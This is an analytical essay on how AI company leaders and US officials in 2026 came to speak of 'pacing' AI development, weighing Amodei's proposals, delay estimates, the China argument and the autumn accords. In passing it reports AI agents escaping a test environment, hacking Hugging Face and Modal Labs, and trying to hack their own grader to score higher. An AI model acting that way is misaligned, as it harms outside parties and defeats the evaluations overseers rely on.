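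Executives and officials follow AI far more closely than participants in persuasion experiments, and they often publish their views. Their statements show when they began to describe slowing down differently and give some clues about why.

### From "untenable" to "must slow"

In his January essay, Amodei saw a path to "a slight moderation" in the pace of AI development, in which democracies would deny authoritarian states advanced chips and use part of the resulting lead to build more carefully. He also thought much stronger measures might become justified, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" than he had then.

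On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. The company disclosed at the same time that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code. Within a week Amodei said the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also suggested reforms that would let the Food and Drug Administration approve AI-discovered drugs faster.

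On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of acceleration, called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

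A week after the disclosure, employees of several AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, which said the world might need "the option to buy time". Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The next day Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language.

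By September some leaders wanted to slow down immediately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Six days later Amodei published his call to slow the pace. He began with the benefits of AI and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which gave him a strong personal reason to hate delay.

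Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing development, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted three chief executives publicly calling for a global slowdown, though saying that a company is considering slowing down is a weaker commitment than saying a slowdown must happen. Musk's position had changed less, since he had signed the pause letter in 2023, but he had also founded an AI company that year.

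On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that developers had to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He offered a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work.

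### Slowing as a way of building

The word "pacing" presents slowing as a way of building. Nobody accuses a builder who lets the concrete set before adding another floor of abandoning the project, failing the families waiting for apartments, or being reckless. Amodei can therefore reject both sides' descriptions of him as either stopping or racing. He is not stopping, because Anthropic still trains models. He says he is not racing either, because by "Race to the Top" he means setting an example that other companies feel pressure to match, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

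He also responds to the comparison with Russian roulette. In November, he wrote that some people imagine building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the probability depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. On this view, how to build AI matters as well as whether to build it.

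Amodei is right that the risk depends on what developers do, but developers who can reduce it still need to know how much remains before they proceed. He believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", while his colleague Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work will be enough. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so whether it would stop depends on what would convince it of that.

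The word "pacing" also helped people with different aims to sign the same statement. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints comments from two OpenAI employees. One wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping" and would fight to ensure that the world did not pause forever. The other, Micah Carroll, thought that governments might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". OpenAI itself endorsed the statement but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Less than seven weeks later, Amodei used the same word for something that had to begin at once.

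Nate Soares, who wants a ban, objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which the signers used to introduce the idea of buying time. He called it "a framing device that bakes in the assumption" that AI is a good thing needing a little extra care. He would rather people think of AI as an explosive. Mowshowitz found this too harsh, although he too would have preferred "potential upside".

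Soares has identified the baseline behind pacing. A slower pace is a precaution with downsides if the default is that companies build AI, but it is a smaller violation if the default is that nobody may build a dangerous technology without permission. Changing the word also doesn't change the harm from delay, since a slowdown that makes a cure arrive a year late hurts patients as much as a pause that does the same.

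### "What would you do with the extra time?"

When Amodei considers a proposal to slow AI, he asks what people would do with the extra time. In his September essay he says that in 2023 there was no good answer, because models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He says that studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like trying to understand human psychology through "experiments on bacteria".

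He answers differently for 2026 because today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people don't. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models became critically capable, and they spent that time on alignment.

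The test is a good one. It is the same condition that decided whether waiting was worthwhile in Gans's model. It also protects Amodei from the suspicion that he always approves of the newest model and fears the next, because he can point to a change between the two dates that affects how useful a delay would be.

But Amodei applies the test to 2023 too narrowly, because he counts only research on the models themselves. The signers of the pause letter wanted safety protocols and outside audits, and neither required models that could deceive anyone. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees, including Amodei, complained that the world still lacked the "technical and governance tools" to control the pace. People could have started building some of those tools in 2023. Amodei also says that more time for public deliberation "is surely a good thing", and that was true in 2023 too.

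A defender of Amodei could reply that the six months would have been wasted, because few legislators were paying attention to AI in early 2023 and committees seldom write good rules for systems that nobody has seen. That is plausible, and it means the answer to his question depends on the people who get the time as well as on the models. By the same reasoning, a delay in 2026 would fail the test if companies did nothing different during it, however informative the models were.

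Anthropic's 14-day wait partly passes this test. The company promises not to use a new model for capability research during the wait, but it could still use the model for safety research. That would give safety researchers a two-week head start with each new model.

### How much slower

Amodei wants a law with a much longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated what each measure would achieve. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he assumes that developers apply the waiting period throughout the years in which AI takes over AI research.

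| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, Anthropic's pledge | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, Amodei's proposed law | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

Amodei calls the six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. They are measuring different things, since a company that starts a training run late can lose a good deal of its lead over a rival while the world gains hardly any time.

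Häggström had earlier described AI developers as driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, and Häggström objected, "You need to stop the car!" In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changes the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day pledge. He calculates that if six more generations of models remain before an AI that nobody can stop, the pledge would give humanity 6 × 14 = 84 extra days.

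That is three times Lifland's longest estimate for the pledge, and Häggström says he chose his assumptions generously. Lifland is more positive, calling the pledge's effect "non-negligible", and thinks companies would benefit from practicing the technique. But he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

If the pledge delayed medical treatments by the same four weeks, and AI would eventually prevent half of the 62 million deaths that occur each year, the wait would lead to about 2.4 million deaths (62 million × 0.5 × 4 ÷ 52). An accelerationist who counts the deaths from delay could therefore regard the pledge as a disaster, while Häggström thinks it offers extremely little. Calling it "pacing" doesn't settle which of them is right, because that depends on how much safety research can achieve in four weeks.

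Häggström's main objection is that Amodei will not wait 60 days unless his competitors do. He considers it an obvious moral principle that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei would reply that he expects others to build AI anyway and that Anthropic's example makes its rivals more careful. Some critics of AI companies call the alternative SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in late November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered him.

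### Leaders who see no need for a common pace

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, treats safety as each company's own duty. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, he said at the White House on September 29 that technology companies had agreed to several layers of audits and controls, and he stressed the need to build public confidence that AI works as intended. On this view, a company that needs more time should take it without waiting for a treaty, and responsibility stays with the people who know the model best.

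A company that slows down alone can lose its customers to a careless competitor. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement, in which employees wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says market forces are enough. There is a good argument for this, since a company whose agents delete a customer's files will lose that customer, and insurers and investors will notice. But markets are much worse at punishing harm to outsiders, such as Hugging Face and Modal Labs, which did not choose to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. Nvidia also earns more when companies build faster, which is a reason to examine Huang's argument closely but not to dismiss it.

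President Trump sees AI as a contest between countries, and he thinks the country that wins it will come out ahead overall. He warns about a risk of slowing, while Zuckerberg and Huang defend a way of managing the risks of building AI.

### The China argument

On September 8, four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios.

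The China argument turns the pause advocates' main accusation against them. In the medical argument, a government that slows AI fails to rescue people who are already ill. In the China argument, it exposes its citizens, without asking them, to the new danger of domination by a foreign power. If Bessent is right about what a Chinese lead would mean, a pause is the reckless choice. People who believe that companies may not impose a large risk on the public have to take this argument seriously, because the same rule applies to governments.

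His remark leaves out the possibility of an agreement that both sides could verify. "Nothing else matters" also cannot be right if there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI altogether, because if that happened, it would matter very little which country had built it.

Amodei shares much of Bessent's fear but proposes a different policy. He wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants to lengthen the American lead with export controls on chips, then use some of that lead to proceed more cautiously. On this view, a country that uses none of its lead for caution is no safer for being ahead. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much else in the essay, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

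The American lead may allow only a short pause. Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company might catch up within about six months of an American pause, while Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. If that estimate is right, his hope would require export controls to lengthen the lead considerably, or China to slow down as well.

Lifland thinks an agreement is probably unavoidable because safety will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He would have the United States pause first, to buy time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed, it would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Bessent thinks a pause would give up the lead, whereas Lifland would use it to start negotiations. Lifland's plan risks China using the pause to catch up and then declining to negotiate, and it depends on the United States being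 able to restart quickly enough.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

On September 29, two weeks after calling warnings about AI a hoax, Trump signed a safety accord with six AI companies. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine names the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

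Both sides could present the accord as consistent with their own position. Amodei wrote that it called for steps similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators inside each company. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president presented it as part of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

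By the time Trump accepted safety measures, nobody was calling them a slowdown, but the companies had also dropped the slower pace itself, if Basu's summary is right. Audits and a slower pace are different policies, so framing isn't needed to explain why he accepted one and not the other.

On the same day, the president changed the language of the debate more directly, with an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The people who signed the October 2025 statement use "superintelligence" for something that nobody has built and that they think nobody should build yet. Whatever the president intended, the order makes their demand to prohibit superintelligence harder to explain. If officials use the name for the chatbots that people already have on their phones, the demand will sound like a call to take those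 away.

The US and Chinese governments have also begun to talk about AI. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and said it would encourage further cooperation. Amodei applauded both steps. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China, in its account of the meeting, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put that in a written statement.

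None of this commits either country to slowing down. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, and Trump gave no details of the guardrails. But the talks weaken the claim that China would refuse to discuss any limits, which some opponents of a pause have treated as certain.

### What moved these leaders

The main statements of 2026 all came soon after events that could explain them.

| Event | Statement that followed |
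|---|---|
| April 7: Anthropic reveals that its Mythos model can find and exploit hidden software flaws. | June 4: Anthropic calls for a global way to pause. |
| July 21: OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked other companies. | July 28: Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier*. |
| September 3: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra. September 8: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic. | September 12: Amodei calls for a slower pace. |
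| Mid-November: Anthropic's shares begin trading. | November 30: Amodei announces the 14-day wait. |

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. The other is the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

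The acceleration can't have been a complete surprise to him. In January he had written that AI was speeding up AI research and might be only a year or two from building the next generation by itself. He called a substantial slowdown untenable in the same essay, so expecting the acceleration had not persuaded him to support one. Seeing it happen, and seeing the attack, may have changed his mind, which would fit his statement in January that stronger action would have to wait for stronger evidence. Altman's case is simpler, since he began to talk about pacing within days of a breach by his own company's agents.

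Events don't fully explain these positions, because people drew different conclusions from the same events. Bessent ruled out a pause seven weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure. Although the administration rejected any talk of slowing AI, it was willing to hold back particular models. Axios reports that the Mythos disclosure had jolted it into acting as a gatekeeper for new models, and in June it took two of Anthropic's models out of use for some weeks.

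Sacks and other critics prefer commercial interest as the explanation. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A cynic could add that Amodei called for a slower pace nine days after a rival released a model that its supporters described as a "generational leap".

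Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the November measures, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that shareholders expected the 14-day wait to cost little, which Lifland's estimates also imply.

But Amodei also had a commercial interest in January, when he argued the opposite. That interest would explain the change only if slowing down had become more profitable since then, and the record doesn't show whether it did. Much of the industry's financial interest is also against slowing down. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, and a real slowdown would threaten that value.

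The July statement is the best evidence that framing mattered, since Mowshowitz credits its wording for many of the signatures. But the drafters also asked for less than a slowdown, and they published it a week after the Hugging Face disclosure. The wording, the smaller request or the timing could have brought in signers who would have refused to sign a call for a pause in June.

Signing rates also varied widely between companies, even though employees read the same text after the same events. According to a count that Mowshowitz reprints, which uses LinkedIn figures for workforce size, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of July 28, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Something other than the wording must explain the difference, perhaps the kind of people each company hires or how much their managers encouraged them to sign.

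Employees may also have influenced their employers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. If Amodei is right, a chief executive with hundreds of employees who have signed a petition has a reason to move toward their position even if their arguments don't convince him. Mowshowitz worries that recruits name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would mislead the other companies about what candidates care about.

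Beliefs may also influence wording. Amodei says that since starting the company, he and his co-founders have weighed the harm of not building against the danger of building too fast, so he knew both framings well when he called slowing untenable. By September, after months of alarming events, he could use a new word, "pacing," to ask for a slower pace without asking anyone to stop. He may have adopted it because he already wanted to slow down.

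Nobody sent the same request under different names to similar groups of executives, so these explanations can't be separated. Public statements are also an imperfect guide to what leaders think. If Coxon is right that executives express more fear in private, some of the change in 2026 may have been in what they were willing to say publicly.
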